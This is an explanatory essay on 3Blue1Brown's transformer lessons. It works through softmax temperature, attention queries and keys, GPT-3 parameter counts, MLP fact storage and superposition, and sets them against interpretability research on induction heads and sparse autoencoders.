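Feucht and colleagues suggest that other information in the vectors interferes. A language model also has to represent things like spelling and grammar. With a different transformation, coding − code + dance gives "dancing". So Sanderson's idea that directions have meaning seems to hold for transformers too, but you may have to filter the vectors before you can see it. Straight directions may not capture everything. The LessWrong article *scientists make sense of shapes in the minds of the models* describes inputs whose vectors form curved shapes, such as cylinders and Swiss rolls.

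### From the last vector to a probability

After the final layer, the model has one vector for each token in the passage, but it uses only the last one to predict the next token. Sanderson's example is a passage about Harry Potter that mentions a least favourite teacher and ends with "Professor". The last vector started out representing only the word "Professor", but now has to contain everything needed to predict "Snape". In training, the model also uses each of the other vectors to predict the token that follows it, so a single passage provides many predictions to learn from.

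The unembedding matrix turns the last vector into 50,257 scores, called logits. The matrix has one row for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the vector. "Snape" gets a high score if the vector points in roughly the same direction as the row for "Snape".

This matrix is the same size as the embedding matrix with the rows and columns swapped, so Sanderson adds another 617,558,016 parameters, bringing his count to about 1.24 billion, or 0.7% of GPT-3's total. But he seems to have counted one matrix twice. In the smallest version of GPT-3, where vectors have 768 numbers, the attention and MLP blocks contain about 85 million parameters and one embedding matrix contains about 39 million. Their sum is close to the 125 million that *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports, while a second matrix would bring it to more than 160 million. The 174.6 billion parameters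 in the paper's appendix also fit only if the largest model uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The correction barely changes Sanderson's total for the whole model, but sharing the matrix means that the score for "Snape" measures how well the last vector lines up with the embedding of "Snape".

Scores can be negative and they don't add up to 1, so they aren't probabilities yet. The softmax function converts them:

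p_i = exp(x_i/T) / Σ_j exp(x_j/T)

Here x_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature, which the user or developer can choose. The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and T = 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the first token's probability is 7.389/11.107, or 66.5%.

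| Temperature | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the highest-scoring token and raising it evens out the probabilities, but the tokens' ranking never changes. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs just pick the highest-scoring token.

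Sanderson has GPT-3 continue "once upon a time there was a" at different temperatures. At 0 it writes a trite version of Goldilocks. At a high temperature it begins a more original story about a young web artist from South Korea, which soon turns into nonsense. OpenAI didn't allow temperatures above 2, so he took the 20 most probable tokens and raised their probabilities to the power of 1/5. For these tokens, this is the same as using a temperature of 5, because (e^x)^(1/5) = e^(x/5). With the whole vocabulary, a temperature of 5 would probably produce nonsense even sooner, since tens of thousands of unlikely tokens would each become more likely.

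Cutting off unlikely tokens is also common, although the chapter doesn't discuss it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the open models used a temperature of 1 and chose only among the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. In the example above, that would leave the first two tokens, which add up to 91%.

### From text predictor to chatbot

People first used GPT-3 to continue stories and essays. Sanderson says in the video that the easiest way to start turning such a model into a chatbot is with a short text, called the system prompt, that describes a user talking to a helpful AI assistant. The user's question follows the system prompt, as in the film script.

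GPT-3 could do a task after being given worked examples in the prompt, typically between 10 and 100, without any change to its parameters. It answered 71.2% of the questions in one trivia test this way, which matched or beat the best models that had been trained further for the test and, like GPT-3, couldn't look anything up.

A prompt changes only the model's input and leaves the weights as pretraining produced them. Sanderson colours the weights blue or red and the data grey, to separate what a model has learned from what it is processing, and a system prompt is grey because it is data.

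Sanderson acknowledges that there is "more to say about an added step of training" needed to make the chatbot work well, but moves on after about eight seconds. The written lesson leaves out both the system prompt and the extra training. That training, which usually includes RLHF, changes the model's weights, and much of what people want from an assistant depends on it. A system prompt can describe an assistant that always tells the truth, but a model that has only learned to predict text may still give a false answer if that is how the text would probably continue.

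## How the series explains attention

In chapter 5, the vector for "king" moves step by step towards Macbeth, but Sanderson doesn't explain there how the model calculates the steps. Chapter 6 is entirely about one part of that calculation, attention, which updates each token's vector with information from other tokens.

Sanderson (2024), in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, begins with words whose meaning depends on their neighbours. A mole can be an animal, a unit in chemistry or a spot on the skin, but the word starts with the same vector every time. The vector for "tower" should move towards Paris and things made of iron if "Eiffel" comes before it, and away from tall things if "miniature" comes before "Eiffel". The information may also have to come from much earlier in the text. If a mystery novel ends with "Therefore the murderer was", the vector for "was" has to take in clues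 from the whole book.

### Queries and keys

Sanderson's main example is the sentence "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest." He starts with a single attention head, one of many that run in parallel, and supposes that all it does is let adjectives change the vectors of the nouns they describe.

The head multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix, W_Q, to get a much shorter vector called the query. In GPT-3, a query has 128 numbers instead of 12,288. Sanderson imagines the query for "creature" as the question "are there any adjectives sitting in front of me?" The head also multiplies each vector by a key matrix, W_K, to get a key of the same length, which he treats as a possible answer. If a key points in roughly the same direction as a query, their dot product is large. In the example, the keys for "fluffy" and "blue" match the query for "creature", and the key for "the"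 doesn't.

The dot products for all pairs of tokens form a grid, which Sanderson draws with a row for each key and a column for each query. The column for "creature" contains a score for each word's relevance to "creature". Softmax, which Sanderson used in chapter 5 to turn scores into probabilities, then makes each column add up to 1. The resulting grid is called the attention pattern.

Separate query and key matrices allow a noun to take in a lot from its adjective while the adjective takes in little from the noun. If attention used dot products of the embeddings themselves, "cat" would always be exactly as relevant to "sat" as "sat" is to "cat". Purdue University's *Notebook 1*, a lesson for graduate students, starts with dot products of this kind, using three-number embeddings for "The", "cat", "sat" and "down".

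A query can look for adjectives "in front" only because the vectors also encode position, and Sanderson again puts off explaining how. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, used sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. It took the height of each wave at the token's position and added these numbers to the token's embedding. Learning the numbers during training worked almost equally well.

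### Scaling and masking

Before the softmax, the program divides every score by √d_k, the square root of the number of entries in a key. Sanderson attributes this to numerical stability, but Vaswani and colleagues give a fuller reason. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so its typical size is √d_k. In GPT-3 that is √128, or about 11.3. If one key scores 11.3 more than another, softmax gives it about 82,000 times as much weight without the division and 2.7 times as much with it.

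Vaswani and colleagues suspect that such lopsided weights hinder training, much as the flat ends of the sigmoid do. Dividing by √d_k is the same as running the softmax at a temperature of 11.3, as chapter 5 uses the term.

The other adjustment is the mask. During training, the model predicts the next token at every position in a passage. At "blue" it has to predict "creature", so the vector for "blue" must not take in information from "creature", which is the answer. The program therefore sets the score to negative infinity wherever the key belongs to a later token than the query. Softmax turns these entries into 0, and each column still adds up to 1.

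### Three tokens by hand

The chapter explains this with pictures, but a small made-up example can show it with numbers. The example uses only "fluffy blue creature", with two numbers in each query and key. The last column contains the value vectors, which the head adds to other tokens' vectors.

| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| fluffy | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
| blue | (0, 1) | (2, −1) | (0, 2) |
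| creature | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The score for the query of "creature" and the key of "fluffy" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. With "blue" it is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3, and with the key of "creature" itself it is −1. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83, 2.12 and −0.71. The exponentials of these are 16.92, 8.34 and 0.49, which add up to 25.75, so the weights are 65.7%, 32.4% and 1.9%. The whole grid, in Sanderson's layout, shows each score before the division and the weight it leads to:

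| | Query: fluffy | Query: blue | Query: creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key: fluffy | 1 → 100% | 2 → 89.3% | 4 → 65.7% |
| Key: blue | masked → 0% | −1 → 10.7% | 3 → 32.4% |
| Key: creature | masked → 0% | masked → 0% | −1 → 1.9% |

The first token has no earlier tokens, so all its weight goes to itself. Without the mask, "creature" would get 31% of the weight in the column for "blue".

The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. For "creature" this gives 0.657 × (2, 0) + 0.324 × (0, 2) + 0.019 × (1, 1), or about (1.33, 0.67). The model adds this to the original vector for "creature", and the sum stands for something more like a fluffy blue creature.

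Vaswani and colleagues write the calculation in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens. In the paper each token is a row, so QKᵀ has a row for each query, and each row of weights adds up to 1. Programmers usually do the same, as in the Python code in *notes on implementing attention*. Sanderson makes each token a column, so his grid is KᵀQ, he applies softmax to each column, and V has to come first, giving V softmax(KᵀQ/√d_k). The numbers are the same, but the grid is flipped along its diagonal, so the masked entries are at the bottom left instead of the top right, where most other pictures have them.

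The word "attend" can also cause confusion. According to the written lesson, "fluffy" attends to "creature". Researchers normally say that the token with the query attends to the tokens with matching keys, so "creature" attends to "fluffy".

The number of entries in the grid is the square of the number of tokens, which Sanderson says makes it hard for developers to let models read longer texts. With GPT-3's 2,048 tokens, a full grid has about 4.2 million entries for each head, and doubling the text would quadruple that. GPT-3 saves some of this work by using sparser attention, which covers mainly nearby tokens, in some layers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that these layers alternate with full-attention layers, so the chapter's full grid is accurate for only about half of GPT-3's layers.

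### Two small matrices instead of one large one

The value vectors come from a third matrix. Sanderson first treats it as a square matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, because it takes in one vector from the embedding space and produces a change to another. Such a matrix would have 150,994,944 parameters, 96 times as many as the query matrix.

He then explains that real models split this step in two. One matrix shrinks the vector to 128 numbers, and another expands the result back to 12,288. Together they have about 3.1 million parameters. This limits all the changes a head can make to a space of at most 128 dimensions, a restriction mathematicians call low rank.

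Sanderson calls the two matrices "value down" and "value up" and warns that nobody else uses these names. In most papers, only the first is called the value matrix, and the second is one block of a large output matrix that serves all the heads in a layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that using the combined matrix is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results. The combined version is popular because computers handle one big multiplication more efficiently, but separate heads are easier to think about.

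In the video's description, Sanderson credits this view to a post in the Transformer Circuits series by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and says he found the post clearer than other sources. Timm (2025) copied the description to a robotics mailing list in *3Blue1Brown explainer video for Attention in Tranformers, the basis of ChatGPT*. It recommends the series to anyone interested in "the herculean task of interpreting what these large networks might actually be doing". It doesn't mention safety, although Elhage and colleagues give safety as the reason for their work, because people keep discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful behaviour in models long after training. As in 2017, viewers have to follow the links to read about risk.

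### 96 heads in each of 96 layers

Adjectives are only one kind of context. "Harry" probably means Harry Potter if "wizard" appears nearby, and the prince if "Queen", "Sussex" and "William" do. Each kind of context needs its own queries, keys and values, so GPT-3 has 96 attention heads in every layer. Each head calculates a change for each token, and the model adds all 96 changes to the token's vector. GPT-3 also has 96 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block.

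| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 12,288 × 128 | 1,572,864 |
| One head | 4 matrices | 6,291,456 |
| One attention block | 96 heads | 603,979,776 |
| All attention blocks | 96 layers | 57,982,058,496 |

The total of just under 58 billion is about a third of GPT-3's parameters, and most of the others are in the MLP blocks. If the value matrices were square instead of split, the attention heads alone would have about 1.42 trillion parameters, eight times as many as the whole model.

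It is also by design that 96 heads times 128 numbers makes 12,288. Vaswani and colleagues divided their much smaller model the same way, using eight heads of 64 numbers for vectors of 512. With this division, the small heads together take about as much computation as one full-sized head.

Sanderson ends the chapter with one reason for attention's success, which is that computers can do most of the calculation in parallel. The recurrent networks that were common before 2017 had to process a text one token at a time, whereas an attention layer processes all positions at once, however long the text is. Vaswani and colleagues trained their basic translation model in 12 hours on eight graphics processors. Sanderson thinks a design that makes further scaling possible has a huge advantage, since scale alone has improved models so much.

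### What researchers find in real heads

Sanderson calls his example of an adjective head "made up" and says that the true behaviour of a head is much harder to parse. He answers "Who knows" when he asks what his query matrix would do with words other than nouns.

Researchers have looked for heads like Sanderson's. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied models that translate from English and checked how often each head gave its largest weight to a grammatically related word. In one English-Russian model, the best head for finding a noun's adjective, as Sanderson's does, was right 74% of the time, but always picking the most common position for an adjective would be right 72% of the time. English adjectives usually stand just before their nouns, so a head that looked one word back would do nearly as well without any grammar. The evidence that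 heads track grammar is much better for other relations. The best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for always picking the most common position.

Voita and colleagues also found heads that nearly always attended to the next or previous word, and one that favoured the rarest word in the sentence. Many of the rest seemed dispensable. When the researchers removed 38 of the 48 heads from the part of the model that processes the English text, translation quality fell by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a standard measure. The heads with recognisable functions tended to be the last removed.

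Induction heads are a better-documented case. Elhage and colleagues discovered them in small models with attention but no MLP blocks, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed them in 34 transformers during training. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears and "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers:

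1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the next. The vector for "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mrs" came before it. (In practice, "Dursley" is several tokens.)
2. The query of the second "Mrs" matches keys that contain "the previous token was Mrs". The induction head therefore attends to "Dursley" and copies it into the prediction.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones the model has never seen together. But it can also make predictions worse. In the first paragraph of Harry Potter, models with induction heads were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

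Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning that a model predicts later tokens better than early ones because it has more preceding text to use. The heads and in-context learning both appeared suddenly in the same short stretch of training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Models with one layer, which can't form the two-step circuit, never got much better at in-context learning. But when the researchers changed the design so that a key could include the previous token, one-layer models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all their in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads and in-context learning appeared together, which could have another cause.

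Later work partly fills this gap. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could pick up patterns in artificial sequences of tokens. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before, though still better than chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. These models are still small, and the task practically requires induction. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied why the heads form. They found that, for a simplified model and task, the training time needed grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length would take about four times as much training.

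Attention is more complicated in the models people use. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about visiting Aunt Sally that broke off after a second "Aunt", and the model correctly continued with "Sally". The heads responsible seemed to combine two searches, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle information from the keys, the model suggested other typical aunt names instead. They had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because some heads compensate for others.

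Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, looked at individual heads of the same model on a broad range of text. They found that one head, which earlier research had identified as helping to measure the width of a line, also has two other jobs. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends from "ability" to "interpret" when "interpretability" is split into those two tokens. The three jobs have nothing obvious in common. After working out what the head does with years, Luger and colleagues tested one year after another and found that it attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that nothing in their analysis had suggested.

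Another of their heads does nearly the opposite of what the chapter's example suggests. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. So a large dot product means only that a query and a key match in the way the head has learned, and a head can learn to match words that don't belong together.

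The same head also attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unimportant "a" in a text about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector for "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the weight from 0.87 to 0.08. So after a few layers, the word at a position may no longer tell you much about what its vector contains. Sanderson prepares viewers for this with the murder mystery, but his grid of labelled words makes it easy to forget.

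*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) gives a further reason to be careful about naming heads. Removing five heads from the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct damaged its answers to questions about adding or subtracting clock times. Restoring the leading head's normal output while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage. But when Quirke moved that output from an addition question to a subtraction question, the model didn't clearly switch to addition. The answer to the first question became more likely, but the increase was larger when both questions asked for the same operation. The head seems to carry general information about the question rather than specify which operation to perform. Quirke's tests of other heads didn't find a clean transfer either, though they covered only about half of the planned combinations of models and tasks.

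Sanderson's warning about his example is therefore justified. The arithmetic in chapter 6 is what real models do, apart from details like GPT-3's sparse layers, but the tidy division of labour between attention heads is invented. A viewer who remembers the fluffy creature better than the warning will think heads are easier to understand than they are.

### How practitioners received the chapter

Four days after the video came out, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) called it "by far the clearest explanation I've seen of the topic anywhere". He also told his readers about manim, the software Sanderson had used to make the animations.

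Others have relied on the chapter for part of their explanations. *Transformers*, a teaching notebook, strongly recommends the video as a more visual and detailed companion. *Attention*, an entry in a developer's online glossary, refers readers to 3Blue1Brown for both self-attention, the kind in GPT-3, and cross-attention, which the video covers in about a minute. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, as in translation.

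These recommendations all come from people who liked the video, so they don't show how many viewers came away confused or how many remember that the adjective head is invented. They do suggest that both beginners and people with technical backgrounds find it useful. On the robotics mailing list, Timm told the other members that if they watched only one 26-minute video about attention, it should be this one. One of them, an engineer who builds prototypes and puts generative AI into products, replied that he would definitely watch it and take notes.

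## How the series explains where facts are stored

If a model continues "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the link between Jordan and basketball must come from the model's parameters, because it isn't in the text. Attention, the subject of chapter 6, mainly moves information between tokens. Chapter 7 covers the other main part of a transformer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which seems to supply much of this knowledge.

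Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, point out that an MLP block has the same basic structure as the digit network of 2017. The model multiplies a token's vector by a large matrix, adds a bias, applies ReLU, multiplies by a second matrix and adds another bias. It then adds the result to the original vector. Each token's vector goes through these steps separately, so understanding what happens to one vector is enough to understand what happens to all of them.

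### A neuron for Michael Jordan

Sanderson's example assumes that one direction in the embedding space stands for the first name Michael, another for the last name Jordan and a third for basketball, and that the three are nearly perpendicular. A vector contains the idea of someone called Michael if its dot product with the Michael direction is 1, but not if the dot product is 0 or negative. Since "Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens, the example also assumes that an earlier attention block has copied the first name into the vector for "Jordan".

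Suppose that the first row of the first matrix, M + J, is the sum of the two name directions. Its dot product with a token's vector E is M·E + J·E, which is 2 for the full name and at most 1 for anyone else. A bias of −1 and ReLU then turn this into a yes or a no:

| Name in the vector | M·E + J·E | After the bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
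| Alexis Jordan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither name | 0 | −1 | 0 |

People call the number in the last column a neuron in a transformer. The block multiplies it by the first column of the second matrix, which in the example is the basketball direction. This adds "basketball" to the vector for Michael Jordan and nothing for everyone else. The same column could also include directions for the Chicago Bulls and the number 23. Without the bias and ReLU, the block would push Michael Phelps half as far towards basketball as Michael Jordan.

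The example's numbers change if the name directions are only "nearly perpendicular." Suppose they are all 85 degrees apart, so any two have a dot product of about 0.087. Michael Phelps then scores 1.26 instead of 1, and the neuron is about a quarter active when it should be inactive. A bias of −1.3 would fix this and still leave 0.87 for Michael Jordan. So a network can tolerate some overlap between directions if it also learns to filter out weak signals.

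### Two thirds of GPT-3

GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each MLP block, four times the length of its vectors. Sanderson says that the factor of four is a design choice and that a clean multiple suits the hardware.

| Part of GPT-3 | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 49,152 × 12,288 | 603,979,776 |
| One MLP block | 2 matrices | 1,207,959,552 |
| All MLP blocks | 96 layers | 115,964,116,992 |

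The MLP blocks have about 116 billion parameters in total, two thirds of the model, and each is exactly twice as large as the attention block before it. Adding the attention blocks and the embedding matrix gives GPT-3's total of 174.6 billion. This count leaves out biases and normalization parameters. Sanderson and Sun put the normalization parameters at about 49,000, which seems to be the number for one layer, but even 96 times as many would hardly change the total.

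Sanderson presents storing facts as "one thought" about what the MLP blocks might do. The evidence for this comes from research on trained models. Most of the parameters are in the MLP blocks, but that doesn't prove the facts are there too.

### What Google DeepMind found in a real model

*How might LLMs store facts* opens with work that a few Google DeepMind researchers published in December 2023, and it uses their example of athletes and their sports. According to the transcript, a conversation with one of the researchers, Neel Nanda, inspired the layout of the lesson.

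The researchers tested Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. To find which parts of the model mattered, they removed some and checked whether it could still tell the sports apart. Early attention layers copy the first name into the vector for the last name. Five early MLP layers then change this vector so that a simple linear test can read the sport from it, and attention heads in later layers carry the sport to the end of the sentence. With everything else removed, the five MLP layers still identified the sport with 86% accuracy.

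This supports the outline of Sanderson's example. Attention brings the two names together, the MLP layers recognise the combination, and the sport ends up as a direction in the vector. But the researchers couldn't trace the lookup to particular neurons, or even to one layer. It seemed to be spread widely across the five layers, which have about 50,000 neurons in total.

They also tested some more specific ideas about how the lookup works. If each neuron recognised a full name in one step, as in the chapter, the neurons that contribute directly to the answer should receive the first and last names separately and combine them. But the inputs to these neurons already depended on the combination, so earlier neurons must have done some of the combining. Another idea was that the first few layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code and later layers look up that code. The sport should then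 be unreadable until the lookup begins, but it became gradually easier to read from layer to layer.

After six or seven months of full-time work, the researchers more or less gave up. They suspect that there may be little to find, because memorising facts is different from learning a rule. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball, so there is no reason to expect training to produce a tidy method. This is plausible, but 1,500 facts is a small sample for 50,000 neurons, and the researchers accepted that someone else might do better.

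Retrieving a stored fact is also complicated. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. Some of the attention heads involved are quite crude, such as those that extract an athlete's sport even when the prompt is about something else.

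Attempts to edit facts also suggest that a fact has no single location. Bau Lab's course page *Factual Association* discusses ROME, a method that changes a fact by altering the weights of an MLP layer. Critics found that they could also change a fact by editing weights outside the place where tests had located it. So a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited place, because the new weights may override the old association.

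Real models have neurons somewhat like Sanderson's. For many well-known people and places, switching on one neuron can be enough to make a model answer as if the prompt had named them, though this doesn't work for every name and works more often for popular ones. The same neuron often responds to misspellings, acronyms and names in other languages.

### More features than dimensions

Near the end of the video, Sanderson says that individual neurons "very rarely represent a single clean feature like Michael Jordan". His example is therefore idealised, like the edge detectors he had hoped to find in the digit network. This time he offers superposition as a possible explanation.

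A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so GPT-3's vectors could represent at most 12,288 features if each feature had its own perpendicular direction. But if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The same applies to the 49,152 neurons in an MLP block. A feature could be a pattern across many neurons, with each neuron taking part in many features. In that case, nobody could find "Michael Jordan" by looking for one active neuron.

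Sanderson calls superposition a hypothesis in the video. The best evidence that training can produce it comes from small networks whose features are all known because researchers made them up. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx and then recover x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each feature had a fixed probability of being 0, and the training loss gave more weight to errors on important features.

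With five features and only two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were active. If they were always active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the other three. As the features became rarer, the network stored more of them, first in opposite pairs and eventually all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more than two.

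Neighbouring points of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, well short of perpendicular. If one feature has the value 1, its two neighbours appear to have the value 0.31 and the other two appear negative. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU turns all four false signals into 0. This is the same trick as changing the bias for Michael Phelps, and it works as long as two features are rarely active together.

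Chapter 7 doesn't mention that superposition works only when few features are active at once. Suppose a vector with 12,288 dimensions is the sum of k random directions of length 1. Measuring one of them with a dot product gives the right value plus an error of about √(k/12,288). With 100 active features the error is about 0.09, which is easy to ignore. With 5,000 it is about 0.64, and you can hardly tell whether the feature is there. So a model may have room for billions of features but can use only a small number at once. Language suits this well, because most topics and people are absent from most texts. Elhage and colleagues mention that language models know about some topics and people whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens.

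The small networks could also calculate with overlapping features. Finding the absolute value of a number normally takes two neurons, one for positive numbers and one for negative ones, so 40 neurons should be enough for 20 numbers. When most of the inputs were 0, a network with 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 20 numbers. Still, these networks are tiny and their data is artificial. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to occur in real models but are much less sure about the geometry.

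Superposition also isn't the only reason why a neuron might respond to unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give an example with one neuron that is either on or off and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. The network can use the neuron in two ways:

- If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts that token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
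- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings because it gives the lower loss. Bricken and colleagues found the same thing in practice. They trained models so that superposition couldn't occur, and many neurons were still hard to interpret.

### The mistake in the demonstration

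Sanderson wrote what he calls "scrappy Python" to show how many nearly perpendicular vectors can fit in 100 dimensions. The program creates 10,000 random vectors and repeatedly nudges them to make them more perpendicular to each other. It then plots the angles between all the pairs, which in the video all seem to be between 89 and 91 degrees.

This was wrong, and Sanderson and Sun explain why in the written lesson. The program's cost function hardly penalized pairs of vectors that pointed in almost the same or almost opposite directions. A few pairs ended up like this, at the far edges of the plot, where nobody noticed them. Sanderson now thinks the result shown in the video isn't possible.

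He is right, as a short calculation proves. By the Welch bound, the average squared dot product between pairs of N vectors of length 1 in d dimensions is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions this is 0.0099, which corresponds to an angle about 5.7 degrees from perpendicular. Pairs at angles between 89 and 91 degrees have dot products no larger than 0.0175, or 0.0003 when squared, so at least 480,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs must fall outside that range to reach the average. "A few pairs" is therefore an understatement, although they make up only about 1% of all pairs. The program may have sorted the vectors into something like 100 perpendicular bundles of 100 nearly identical vectors.

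The same bound allows at most 103 vectors in this range, barely more than the 100 that can be exactly perpendicular. Random vectors have an average squared dot product of 0.01, so the nudging couldn't have reduced the average by more than 1%.

The general claim about exponential growth is still true, and random vectors are enough to show it. The probability that two random directions have a dot product outside the range from −ε to ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/2). N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs outside this range is at most N²exp(−dε²/2). This is less than 1 if N is smaller than exp(dε²/4), so at least one set of N vectors has no such pairs.

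| Dimensions | Allowed angles | ε | exp(dε²/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89° to 91° | 0.0175 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 85° to 95° | 0.0872 | 1.2 |
| 12,288 | 89° to 91° | 0.0175 | 2.5 |
| 12,288 | 85° to 95° | 0.0872 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
| 116,000 | 85° to 95° | 0.0872 | 5 × 10^95 |

The formula is useful only when it gives a number above d, because d perpendicular vectors always fit in d dimensions. It gives a smaller number in 100 dimensions, and also in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions if the angles must be within one degree of perpendicular. Allowing five degrees in GPT-3's case gives about 14 billion directions. The written lesson now uses 85 to 95 degrees in its explanation, while the video still has the original range.

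The figures in the correction come from a viewer, Nick Yoder, who wrote to Sanderson. Yoder estimates that GPT-3's vectors have room for well over 40 billion directions at 85 degrees, probably more than 10^17, and that 116,000 dimensions probably have room for over 10^160. These estimates are higher than the numbers in the table because the table gives only the minimums from the simplest argument. If you start with more random vectors and throw away one from every bad pair, at least exp(dε²/2)/4 remain. That is about 5 × 10^19 for GPT-3 and more than 10^190 for 116,000 dimensions, and both of Yoder's estimates are below these minimums.

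Yoder also wrote an article on the subject. The user lawrenceyan posted it to the technology forum Hacker News as *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*, where it drew 94 comments. One commenter complains that the article has basic inconsistencies and analyses what mathematicians call spherical codes without citing any work on them. The criticism may be fair, but it doesn't affect the figures in Sanderson's correction.

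The geometry shows how much room a model has for nearly perpendicular directions, but not how much of that room it uses. In the video, Sanderson says that superposition "might partially explain" why models improve so much with size (the written lesson omits "partially"). That may be right, but larger models seem to keep their directions closer to perpendicular instead of packing in as many as they can. Finding nearly perpendicular directions in a trained model also doesn't prove much, because *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong article, reports the same geometry in random, untrained vectors.

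### Looking for features with sparse autoencoders

If features are patterns across many neurons, researchers need a way to find those patterns. Sanderson gives interested viewers a search term, "sparse autoencoder", and links to Anthropic posts about it. He describes it in one sentence, as a tool for extracting "what the true features are".

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of another network. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. The autoencoder takes the list of 512 activations, x, and calculates a longer list of features:

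f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

It then approximates x by multiplying each feature's direction by that feature's value in f and adding the results. Training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the size of the values in f. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to represent each x with as few features as possible. Without the penalty, the problem would not be solvable in practice, because there would be endless ways to write 512 numbers as a sum of thousands of directions.

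Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion sets of activations, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. One of the original neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many of the features were much more specific. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron was equivalent to this feature, which had substantial weights on 27 of them. An autoencoder for a second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature.

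Bricken and colleagues admit picking this and a few other examples because they were easy to analyse. Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and gives more general figures. A single neuron accounted well for only 4% of the features, two to ten neurons for another 4%, and the remaining 92% were spread over more than ten. This supports what Sanderson says about individual neurons, at least for very small models.

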